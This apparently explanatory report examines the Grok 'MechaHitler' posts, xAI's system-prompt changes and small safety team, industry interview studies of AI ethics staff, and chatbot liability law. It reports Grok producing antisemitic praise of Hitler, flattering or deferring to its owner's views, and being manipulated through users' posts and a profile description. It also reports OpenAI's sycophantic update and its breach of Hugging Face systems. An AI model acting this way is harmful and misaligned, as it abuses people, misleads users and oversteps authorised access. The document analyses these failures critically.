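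Grok is available as an app and a website, and it also has an account on X. Anyone on X can tag it in a post, and it replies publicly, usually in under 450 characters. An offensive reply can therefore reach millions of people, rather than the one person who normally sees an answer from ChatGPT. Musk merged xAI with X in March 2025, and his rocket company, SpaceX, took over the combined business in February 2026.

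Grok had caused problems before July. In February 2025 users found that someone at xAI had told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. He said Musk was not involved and xAI had removed the instruction as soon as users pointed it out. In May Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball and taxes. It also wrote that it was "skeptical" that around six million Jews had died in the Holocaust. xAI attributed the South African replies to an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt. It promised to publish Grok's prompts and to make sure employees "can't modify the prompt without review".

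Musk complained that Grok still sounded too left-wing. In June it wrote that right-wing political violence in America had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. That was true, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), but Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) reported that he planned to have a later version of Grok rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and to retrain the model on the result. He also asked X users for training material that was politically incorrect but true. The replies included claims that secondhand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man.

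### From the new instructions to the shutdown

On Friday, July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". At 7:01 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday, xAI added several lines to the published system prompt, according to The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* (2025). Among other things, xAI told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and that its replies should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. xAI had gone less far in the previous version, where it warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media, Fortune (2025) reported.

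xAI says it then changed a separate piece of code at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday, 31 hours after the published edit. On Tuesday, Grok replied to a thread about a troll account in the name of Cindy Steinberg, which had celebrated the deaths of children in a Texas flood. Grok attached the name to a picture of a woman who seems to have had nothing to do with the account. It added "every damn time", a catchphrase antisemites use about Jewish surnames. A user asked which 20th-century figure would deal best with the problem, and Grok answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question." Asked why, it recommended rounding people up and putting them in camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character, and wrote violent rape stories when users prompted it to.

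The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. Pacific time, when xAI stopped the text replies. xAI also deleted the line about politically incorrect claims that day, and in the evening it announced that it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". This sounds like an output filter, similar to the one DeepMind had tested four years earlier, and implies xAI had no effective filter on the account until then. A toxicity classifier might well have missed "every damn time", because recognizing the phrase as antisemitic requires knowing the meme, but praise for Hitler's camps is among the easiest things for one to catch.

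### Testing xAI's explanation

xAI apologized on the night of July 11 for Grok's "horrific behavior". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) gives the details. According to xAI, Monday's update had accidentally brought back a set of "deprecated" instructions, meaning old ones that the company no longer intended to use. Its engineers ran ablations, which means that they took out parts of the instructions to see which ones were causing the bad replies. They blamed three lines. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging". xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to repeat hate speech from the thread and to ignore its "core values" in order to be engaging.

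That mechanism is plausible, since neo-Nazi accounts were goading Grok that day. But xAI had instructed Grok to match the tone of the posts it answered, and the danger of doing so was well known. Microsoft had blamed the same behavior in 2023 for Bing's hostile replies.

xAI also stated that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a passage quoted by KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Some evidence supports this. By all reports, people who used Grok privately, outside the public account, did not get such replies, according to thezvi, in *No, Grok, No*. The New York Times later showed how far the instructions alone could move Grok's answers. Its reporters put 41 political questions to Grok with the different system prompts that xAI had used over time. By July 11, The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed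 Grok’s answers* reports, the changes had pushed the answers to the right on more than half the questions. A business version without these instructions was much more neutral, much like ChatGPT or Gemini. The test measured political slant and not hatred, but it suggests that the model did not lean to the right by itself.

The published system prompts fit xAI's account less well. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about not being afraid to offend people appears nowhere in their history. The omission may be innocent, since xAI began publishing the prompts only in May and an instruction dropped before then would not be in the public file. But in that case the file did not contain every instruction Grok could receive, and xAI was less open than it had promised in May.

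xAI's list of causes also leaves out its own deliberate changes. It does not include the line about politically incorrect claims, which the company had deleted on the day of the posts. A user quoted by thezvi noticed that a larger edit two days before the posts had removed warnings to be careful with posts on X and web search results. xAI blamed Monday's accident for making Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", but it had apparently just taken out a safeguard against that very problem. Before the Hitler posts, Grok had also told a user that Jewish executives in Hollywood promoted "progressive ideologies" that some people saw as subversive. If it wrote this before Monday night, the old code cannot be the cause.

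Musk contradicted the claim that the model was not at fault. In a July 12 post reproduced by Maginative (2025), he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". A foundation model is the general model on which a company builds its products. Musk was discussing how hard it was to avoid both "woke" answers and "MechaHitler", so he may not have meant to explain the 16 hours in particular. Still, he expected a new foundation model to do much better.

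Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University who once worked at Twitter, also suspected Grok's training. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, he said that a company should train a model not to write hateful text and run a program that detects it. Relying on a single line in a prompt to keep Grok from Nazi rhetoric, he said, would be like "attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". thezvi was confident that the published line would not have had this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. He thought xAI might have fine-tuned Grok towards right-wing views and made its behaviour worse in general, since training a model to behave badly in one area can make it behave badly in others. Both men commented before xAI named the three older lines, which are more provocative than the one they had seen.

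Both explanations could be true. The new instructions probably set off the posts, since the posts began and ended with the update, while the training had left Grok with little resistance to such instructions. Outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed without knowing what was in the training data. Either way, xAI could have found the problem by testing the instructions on a few hostile threads before releasing them.

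xAI soon allowed politically incorrect answers again. Grok 4, which it launched the day after the Hitler posts, had permission to make such statements if it could support them, according to The Decoder. On July 15 the company restored a similar permission for the account on X. It evidently regarded this instruction as good policy and the abuse as a separate fault. It may be right that the line alone was harmless, but bringing it back within a week suggests that disagreement about what a chatbot should say mattered here at least as much as technical difficulty.

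Some of the remaining problems were harder to foresee. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found jokes about the July posts and answered "MechaHitler". xAI fixed this by telling it not to trust outside sources about its own identity (Willison, 2025). In August 2026, users used a profile description to get offensive messages from the X account, according to IBTimes UK (2026). Any chatbot that reads strangers' text is exposed to similar tricks.

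### Usage targets and a small safety team

The best evidence about xAI's priorities comes from *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. They interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and obtained internal documents. After Musk left his government post in May 2025, he became a constant presence at xAI. Two people said that in meeting after meeting he promoted a new measure called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people talked to Grok. This measure rewards long conversations even more directly than return visits, the measure OpenAI was relying on at about the same time.

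Two of the Post's sources said that xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. This team was responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. A small group of senior leaders shared responsibility for product safety and the model's behavior, so the figure doesn't cover everyone who worked on safeguards. But three of those leaders announced their departures in early December.

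xAI originally told several teams to skip sexual material when they labeled data, so that Grok would not learn to produce it. Two people said that rule had changed by the summer. One employee said the company now allowed workers to label AI-generated sexual images of people, and another said a team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations. xAI had asked staff to sign a waiver, which the Post obtained, accepting that their work might expose them to "disturbing" content. The Post also verified the instructions for Ani, a flirtatious animated companion, which told the chatbot to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and to be extremely jealous. Because someone at xAI had to write those instructions, they are much better evidence of intent than a bad reply would be.

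Safety staff at X repeatedly warned management that the company's AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Two people said it was hard even to find out which team at xAI to contact. In June 2025, a post about Grok undressing women in photos drew more than 27 million views. xAI nevertheless built its image-editing tools into X in December, and users made huge numbers of sexualized images of real people. In January, the company limited image generation to paying users, then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing, but only where such images were illegal.

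xAI therefore stopped the Hitler posts within a day, but took about seven months to restrict an abuse that users had publicly pointed out. Part of the difference may be technical, because turning off an account's text replies is simple. The commercial effects also differed. During the uproar over the images, Grok rose into the top ten free iPhone apps, and its average daily downloads in the first 19 days of January were 72% higher than in the same part of December. The downloads don't prove that xAI delayed in order to gain users, but they show that a scandal over safeguards need not hurt a chatbot's popularity.

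Neither Musk nor the two companies answered the Post's detailed questions. Musk said publicly that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". He said Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal, and that when "adversarial hacking" of its prompts led to something unexpected, the company fixed the bug immediately. After the scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs, including one for building models that detect abuse and threats to children.

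xAI did not lose much government business over the July posts either. Cooper (2025) notes that the Pentagon gave it a $200 million contract anyway. Branch (2026), an advocate at the consumer group Public Citizen, reports in *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* that the Defense Department later decided to use Grok on its classified networks. A July 2025 executive order against "woke AI" required federal agencies to buy models free of ideological bias, which may have made Grok's reputation an advantage in selling to the government.

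### Former staff and the Kim lawsuit

Other former employees described an even weaker safety effort. One said in The Verge's *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (2026) that "safety is a dead org at xAI" and that the company had let its safety team go and kept little or no review of its models. Another said Musk was pushing for a less restricted model because he saw safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

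These people spoke anonymously after leaving, and some were setting up companies of their own. Their claim that there was no safety work at all is hard to reconcile with the two or three people the Post counted, or with Nolan's (2026) report that co-founder Jimmy Ba led research and safety efforts until he left in February 2026. The accounts agree that the effort was tiny for a company of xAI's ambitions. Musk, by contrast, said that some of that winter's departures were part of a reorganization to "improve speed of execution". Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reports that he wrote in March that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it, but he did not say that weak safeguards were among its faults.

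Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court on June 9, 2026. He had joined xAI in 2024 as an early member of the post-training team, which fine-tunes the model, and later led work on its research tools. According to *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a summary by an employment law firm, Kim alleges that he repeatedly warned xAI's leaders that Grok lacked adequate safeguards against discrimination, misinformation and help with weapons. He says the company fired him in September 2025, days before he was due to present his safety findings to its leaders, and that he lost shares as a result.

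Kim's complaint cites the "MechaHitler" posts as proof that he was right. It also says that he worked on reassessing Grok's political bias and discriminatory tendencies after those posts, according to Syzov's (2026) Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report. If so, xAI assigned at least one experienced engineer to the problem. Barrientos reports in *AI Safety Engineer Claims xAI Fired Him for Raising Grok Concerns* that Kim also alleges that Ba ignored safety directives before firing him.

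The complaint gives only Kim's side, and he has money and a reputation at stake. He is now president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, according to The American Bazaar. The timing of his dismissal, just before a presentation, looks suspicious but does not rule out a reason unrelated to safety. California law protects workers who report what they reasonably believe to be a danger to the public, even if they tell only their supervisors. The case may therefore depend on why xAI fired him. A trial could also reveal messages showing what xAI's leaders knew about Grok's hateful replies before July, which neither the company nor the press has established. New Mexico has since sued xAI, alleging that it ignored warnings from staff, after similar lawsuits by Virginia and Oregon.

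### The case for fewer restrictions

Musk's criticism of other chatbots has some basis. Companies train chatbots to give what they consider good answers, and their choices involve political judgments. Even Brin thought Google's text model leaned left. A user quoted by thezvi said it was very hard to make a model trained with RLHF even "centrist". People who disagree with the usual assumptions can reasonably want a chatbot that doesn't share them, and they gain little from a market in which every company sets the same limits.

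Restrictions also do harm when filters suppress harmless text about minorities or models needlessly refuse requests. Musk's stated rule for images is that Grok should obey the law of each country or state, which at least lets legislatures, rather than a company's policy staff, decide what to restrict.

Grok's defenders can also point to its openness. Users found the February instruction about Musk and Trump because they could read the prompt, and Babuschkin said this showed that "the system is working as it should". The researcher Andrew Critch similarly wrote that the July posts were bad news but had appeared on a public site where anyone could see them. Meta's rules for romantic chats with children, by contrast, stayed secret until somebody leaked them.

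The offensive screenshots are not a fair sample of Grok's replies either. Thousands of people were trying to provoke it, and a blunt chatbot will eventually say something outrageous if someone tries enough times. Some users may have hidden instructions in their posts. Grok's replies that week were also not all right-wing. For example, it told people that Trump had gutted the National Weather Service.

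These arguments support answering a wider range of questions, but they don't justify abusing a stranger because of a Jewish-sounding surname, and xAI never tried to defend that. Musk's legal standard would not have prevented such abuse, because most hateful text is legal in the United States. When xAI called the posts "horrific", it accepted that a chatbot needs some limits beyond the law. It then had to decide what those limits were and test whether Grok's answers stayed within them.

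xAI had also replaced some of the usual limits on Grok with others that suited its owner better, which is harder to defend than the position it advertised. The February instruction told Grok to ignore a particular kind of criticism of two powerful men. In July 2025, Grok sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions on subjects such as immigration. xAI explained that the model had no opinion of its own and searched for the company's, and the company instructed it to stop. According to CBS News, xAI used its training documents to tell the people who rate Grok's answers to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", but also told them that Grok should not impose an opinion on users.

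### Grok beside other chatbots

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that fights antisemitism, compared six companies' models between August and October 2025. According to ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), its researchers held more than 25,000 chats on 37 topics covering prejudice against Jews, prejudice against Zionists, and extremism. They used survey questions, open requests, longer conversations, document summaries, and images. People and AI systems assessed the replies.

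Grok scored 21 out of 100 in the ADL's ranking of how well chatbots detect antisemitism, behind Claude (80), ChatGPT (57), DeepSeek (50), Gemini (49) and Meta's Llama (31) (Swindle, *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism*). The researchers imitated average users rather than people with bad intentions, so xAI can't blame this result on manipulation. Grok did well on survey questions, where a model only has to respond to a statement, according to Gizmodo. Models did worst on average when asked to summarize documents. Some produced arguments for the idea that Jews control the financial system, without any warning or counterargument.

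Models earn points for detecting harmful or false theories and educating the user about them, so the score doesn't measure how often they write hateful text. A model that neutrally summarizes an antisemitic pamphlet would lose points, even if the user had a good reason to want a neutral summary. People also disagree about when criticism of Zionism becomes prejudice, so part of the ranking depends on the ADL's view. The ADL doesn't seem to have had a grudge against Musk, since it defended him earlier in 2025 when many observers thought one of his gestures resembled a Nazi salute. Most of the models it tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, are now out of date.

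Even so, the 59-point gap between the best and worst models is too large to explain by disputes over definitions alone. All six companies faced the same difficulties with web data and context, yet Anthropic's model did far better than the rest. Llama also scored low, although Meta had not sold it as an "anti-woke" chatbot, so a model can do badly on this test without any policy of fewer restrictions.

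Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Grok from November 2025 to January 2026 and rated its risk "Unacceptable" (*Grok and @grok on X*, 2026). Testers used accounts for teenagers aged 13 to 17 and avoided sophisticated tricks. They tried the app, the website and the account on X, with the children's setting both on and off. With that setting on, Grok wrote an insulting joke about obese people when a tester using a 14-year-old's account asked for one. It also completed ambiguous sentences with stereotypes that the tester had not mentioned. The review doesn't report how often Grok did these things or cover other companies' chatbots, so it can't show whether Grok was worse than its rivals.

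The testers found that Grok's public account on X allowed more stereotypes, abuse and conspiracy theories than the app or website did. Some of this may be hard to avoid, because the account has to reply in a few lines, often during other people's arguments. But xAI already had a version with stricter limits, and it kept the looser one on the account whose replies anyone could read and share.

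## What ethics staff at technology companies say in interviews

Google removed both leaders of its Ethical AI team, Microsoft closed its ethics and society team, and Meta dispersed its Responsible AI team. These cases could be exceptions, because reporters look for conflict and satisfied employees rarely leak documents. Researchers have interviewed staff at many companies to find out how common such problems are. Most of their studies cover AI in general, including software that screens patients or borrowers, so they are better evidence of how companies treat ethics staff than of how much toxic text results from that treatment.

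### Who agreed to talk

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people. Of these, 21 worked or had worked on responsible AI, and the other four worked on machine learning without that focus. Their companies ranged from about 6,000 employees to hundreds of thousands. Ali conducted all the interviews by video and changed the names of the people and their employers.

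The researchers had contacted more than 150 people, so at most one in six took part. Many of the others cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from their company's lawyers. People with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, but those with the worst experiences may have been the most afraid to. The researchers also told participants they were interested in barriers and challenges, which invites complaints. The interviews can therefore help explain how ethics work fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

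The participants mostly found engineers and product managers friendly. They complained mainly that senior leaders had hired them without giving them enough authority, time or money. They had to persuade product teams one at a time, and they sometimes gave up on teams that weren't interested. One participant avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams "make a better product" instead.

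### How a request for a delay can fail

An invented case shows how the obstacles participants described can add up. Lena works on responsible AI at a large company that is about to add a writing assistant to its email program. She finds that the assistant sometimes writes insulting replies to people with Muslim names. She wants to delay the launch by four weeks so the company can pay for better-labeled examples and retrain its filter.

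The product team first consulted Lena three weeks before the launch, after it had trained the model. According to Ali and colleagues, such late requests were common, but ethics staff had much better experiences when teams involved them at the design stage. If the team had consulted Lena at that stage, she could have requested better data without asking for a delay.

The product manager agrees that the replies are awful, but her superiors have set the launch date with investors in mind. One participant summed up the usual response as "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

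The manager then asks what rate of insulting replies would be acceptable. Engineers asked one participant a similar question about fairness: "Is it 80%? 85%?" He had no good answer, because neither the law nor research provided a threshold. Lena can't name one either, so the manager asks whether the delay would at least pay for itself. A former intern at a company that depended on engagement told Ali that his job had been to find proof that the company would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by restraining it. He never saw such proof while he was there.

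Suppose 0.3% of the assistant's users see an insult in the first month, and each of them becomes ten percentage points more likely to quit. A perfect filter would then lower the share of users who quit by only 0.03 percentage points. If about 20% quit anyway, an A/B test would need roughly 28 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A filter's drawbacks, such as slower replies, affect everyone and show up much sooner. A company that acts only on measurable gains will therefore tend to neglect serious but rare harms.

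Ethics staff depend on personal relationships more than most employees do, so they lose more when a company reorganizes its teams. Lena, for example, takes her request to a vice president who has supported her before, but the latest reorganization has just moved him to another division. One former intern had three different bosses in three months.

Lena can still object loudly, but her colleagues' bonuses and promotions may depend on the launch. One man told Ali that he had left his job because he expected to find a serious problem eventually and would have no protection if he reported it. Several participants mentioned Gebru's exit from Google as a sign of what could happen to people who raise problems, especially those from marginalized groups. Lena drops the matter, and the assistant launches on time.

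Nobody in this story wants the assistant to insult people, but the executives are responsible for the result because they chose the launch date and the measures of success. Managers at real companies have also sometimes refused when ethics teams asked for a delay to fix a problem, according to Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), an article based on an interview with Ali.

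Managers might say that Lena's evidence was thin, or that a month's delay would deprive millions of people of a useful tool. A director at a large company, one of the four participants who did not work in responsible AI, told Ali that a small team could not audit every product and that each group had its own standards. His point about workload is reasonable, but he also said that ethical problems rarely surfaced at his company, which academics had repeatedly criticized for racial bias in its algorithms.

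The study includes little else from that side. The researchers asked ten product managers they knew at large technology firms about responsible AI, and six replied. Only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six acquaintances are far too few to generalize from, but if their answers are typical, many products never reach someone like Lena.

### What other interviews found

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, found many of the same obstacles before the dispute at Google. In late 2019 they interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations, mostly in the United States. Eleven volunteered for responsible AI work outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Most commonly, their organizations acted only when the press or regulators pushed them. Some participants had learned to use this pressure by asking in meetings, "What if ProPublica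 [an investigative news organization] found out about ...?" Microsoft, Meta and xAI similarly changed their chatbots after bad publicity in later years.

Rakova and colleagues also asked what helped. At a few organizations, product teams had to have their systems evaluated, staff could take a problem to senior management, and responsible AI was part of somebody's paid job. Some companies had specialists who worked within one product group or across several. Individual effort mattered too. One participant took screenshots of a system's bad results and sent them to influential colleagues to win support. Six of the 26 participants worked in product management, but all were involved in responsible AI, so they can't speak for managers who ignore it.

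*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent survey of this research, reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry. More than 120 of the studies, from 2019 to 2025, reported that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Start-ups had even more trouble finding time for it than large companies did.

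The review also found progress. Before 2023, testing a system for bias often depended on one enthusiast or followed a scandal. Since then, more companies have created specialized jobs and regular procedures. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they felt the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Ali's interviews took place around the middle of this change, so they may give too negative a picture of the largest companies today.

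Lack of training is an obstacle, as well as lack of authority. Many of the studies found that even people assigned to ethics work lacked the training for it. In one study, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify their model. Even with the power to stop a launch, an employee who relied on a poor test might block a harmless product or approve a harmful one.

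Agreement among 120 studies is weaker evidence than it may seem. The interview studies had an average of 27 participants each, and only nine of the 161 studies included anyone from Asia. Many researchers find participants through friends and referrals, as Ali and Rakova did, so they may repeatedly interview similar people. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, which has an interest in how such work is perceived, though their conclusions are unflattering to the industry.

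Most of the studies cover older kinds of AI, such as software that predicts or classifies, which makes them less useful for judging chatbots. Deng and colleagues call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the pace and the stakes may create different problems. Until that research is done, outsiders have to learn about these companies mostly from leaks, lawsuits and former employees.

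### How much research companies publish

In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024) counted research papers to measure effort across the whole industry, which interviews can't do. They collected about 680,000 papers that companies with at least one AI patent had published between 2010 and 2022, and 5.3 million from 100 leading American universities. They used a trained classifier and, separately, a keyword search to find those on the ethical, social and legal effects of AI.

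Nearly 90% of the companies with AI patents had published no research on responsible AI. Among companies that published any AI research, 11.2% did work on responsible AI that Ahmed and colleagues considered substantive. Leading AI companies published significantly less research on responsible AI than conventional AI research, and less of it than leading universities did. Some companies were becoming more active, though. The Stanford AI Index 2022, which Ahmed and colleagues cite, reported that the number of papers with industry co-authors at leading responsible AI conferences had risen by 71% in a year.

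Ahmed and colleagues also tried to measure whether such research influences products. They examined 32 million citations from patents to papers and found that companies' patents rarely cite research on responsible AI. Patent citations are a weak test, because a company can add a toxicity filter to a chatbot without patenting anything.

A company's publications can also understate the work it does. Staff may test a model for months and publish nothing, and Google's reviewers toned down some of its researchers' papers. The data end in 2022, just as chatbots became popular.

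*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), a study of research on generative AI, found that only 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic papers dealt with high-risk areas or with what happens after release. None of the 22 papers on behavioral topics (six corporate and 16 academic) covered addiction or the relationships that people form with chatbots. Meta and xAI were selling or developing companion chatbots at about that time.

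### David Robinson leaves OpenAI

In October 2026, David Robinson, a senior OpenAI employee, made a complaint much like those in the interviews. He had spent three and a half years at the company and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic, he wrote that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. He told NPR that OpenAI's "culture is broken", as Simon (2026) reports in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

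Robinson objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this method "guarantees periodic failures". He says the failures grow as the systems become more capable, and he wants standards closer to those of nuclear power plants.

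OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. It had also delayed a model's release over safety concerns, according to KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). The delay shows that OpenAI will sometimes hold a product back, but not whether staff below senior leadership can bring about such a delay.

Robinson was mainly worried about harms other than abusive or false text. His example was OpenAI's breach of systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Trial and error is easier to defend when the mistake is a rude reply, which may hurt someone but which the company can correct, than when it is a break-in at another company. But trial and error with text can still do harm. An OpenAI update in April 2025 flattered users and encouraged some of their dangerous ideas before the company withdrew it. Robinson's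 account is useful mainly because he describes the same pressure to launch that Ali's participants did, from inside a company that the interview studies have barely covered.

### Evidence for mandatory reviews and vetoes

There is no strong evidence that any particular way of organizing ethics staff works. Only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed included a controlled experiment, and the interviews record employees' opinions of how they were organized without measuring whether it prevented harm.

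Mandatory review at the start of a project has the most support. A small minority of Ali's participants worked at companies where product teams had to complete an impact assessment early on. If the assessment identified a sensitive use, a committee had to approve the product. The participants mostly liked this system, and many compared it to the checks companies already run for security and privacy. Under this system, Lena would have been involved before the model was trained, without having to persuade anyone to see her.

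A team can still treat a review as a form to fill in. Ali warned in the Stanford HAI article that teams might tick the steps they were willing to take and skip the hard questions. A review is also of little use if nobody has to act on the result or if it omits the relevant fault. Google launched Bard even though reviewers had concluded that it wasn't ready. In April 2025, OpenAI had safety tests that could block a release, but none of them measured flattery.

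The power to stop a launch would deal with the second problem, but the case for it rests on argument rather than evidence. Rakova and colleagues presented their early findings at a workshop and asked 13 small groups to suggest improvements. Several recommended giving people at many levels of a company a veto that nobody could overrule. The participants were already interested in responsible AI and were discussing an imaginary company. Deng and colleagues report that internal review boards are rare and often lack clear authority, so researchers have had few real vetoes to study.

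Giving ethics staff a veto could also make a company too cautious, because they may be blamed for approving a harmful chatbot, while few people will complain about a useful one that was never released. One compromise would let a manager overrule them only by giving written reasons and accepting responsibility. Similarly, Deng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require companies to justify their trade-offs and show what they did about each risk they found.

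Changing what companies reward might help too. Some of Ali's participants proposed bonuses for teams that make a product less biased or cancel a harmful one, but nobody seems to have tested this. The evidence is slightly better for including such work in employees' performance targets. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which staff kept up the tedious job of documenting their models after their employers made it a performance target.

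Participants in Ali's study agreed that regulation would make leaders take ethics seriously, particularly if it carried fines. Stanford HAI's *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), a policy brief by the same researchers, adds that the law could protect ethics workers. Experience with privacy supports the participants' view. Privacy is the concern with the most established laws, and it came first in all four surveys in Deng and colleagues' review that asked AI practitioners to compare concerns. But rules can also produce empty paperwork. Some American employers responded to anti-discrimination law with new procedures that changed little.

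## Legal liability for what chatbots produce

Ethics staff often struggle to get a safeguard approved because the company would pay for it, while other people suffer most of the harm it prevents. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and prevents $100 million of harm to others. If the company expects to pay for only 10% of that harm in damages and settlements, leaving the safeguard out costs it $10 million, half the cost of installing it. Installing the safeguard is cheaper only if the company expects to pay for more than 20% of the harm.

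The less harm a safeguard prevents for its cost, the larger the share of that harm a company must expect to pay for before the safeguard saves it money. If a safeguard costs $20 million and prevents $25 million of harm, the share must exceed 80%. In practice it is often low, because many victims never sue and those who do may be unable to prove that a chatbot caused their loss. For much toxic text, the share is zero in the United States because the text is legal. The main lawsuits have therefore concerned false accusations against named people, conversations that came before a death, and Grok's sexual images.

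### Section 230 and a model's own words

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. If a man writes on Facebook that his neighbor is a thief, the neighbor can sue him but not Meta.

Section 230's protection covers only information from "another information content provider", and the law counts anyone who helps create or develop information as a provider of it. If Meta's chatbot calls someone a thief, Meta has arguably made the accusation itself. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, that Section 230 does not apply to ChatGPT because OpenAI "is the publisher of ChatGPT output".

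A company sued over a chatbot's output could argue that the user wrote the prompt and that the model was trained on other people's web pages. This argument is strong if a user pastes in a false accusation and asks the chatbot to correct the spelling, but weak if the chatbot invents a criminal accusation in response to a neutral question. An AI summary of a libelous web page is an intermediate case.

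AI companies have shown little confidence in Section 230 as a defense. OpenAI did not rely on it in *Walters v. OpenAI*, an early defamation case, and Character Technologies did not raise it in its first motion to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an early wrongful death case. In a 2023 Supreme Court hearing about YouTube, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law would not protect AI-generated text, but the court did not decide the question.

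Plaintiffs can also sue over a product's design instead of its words. In November 2025, a California judge rejected the Section 230 defense in cases about social media and young people's mental health (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). Another California judge tentatively did the same in the state's case against TikTok (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge*). None of these cases was about a chatbot, but if a platform can be liable for the design of a feed that its users fill, a chatbot company will find it harder to claim immunity for how it trained its model.

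### False statements about people

In May 2023 Fred Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit. ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters had nothing to do with the case. He sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for the company without a trial.

The judge found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the claim as fact, because ChatGPT warned users about errors and Riehl soon confirmed that the claim was false. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. He could not prove even ordinary carelessness, and he conceded that he had suffered no actual loss.

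If other courts follow this reasoning, a warning on the screen could protect a company about as well as a more accurate model would, for far less money. But Walters was an unusually weak case. Someone who lost a job because an employer believed a false statement from ChatGPT would have a much stronger one.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, had a stronger claim against Meta because he had complained before he sued. Meta's chatbot had falsely linked him to the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol. By his account, he alerted Meta in August 2024, and its AI was still making false claims about him months later. After such a complaint, a company can no longer say it didn't know about the problem. Starbuck sued in April 2025. Meta settled that August and took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI, so no court ruled on *Starbuck v. Meta*.

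Neither outcome binds other courts. Together they give companies a reason to post warnings and correct errors about people who complain. They give companies little reason to reduce false statements in general, because most people will never find out what a chatbot has told a landlord or employer about them.

### Conversations before a death

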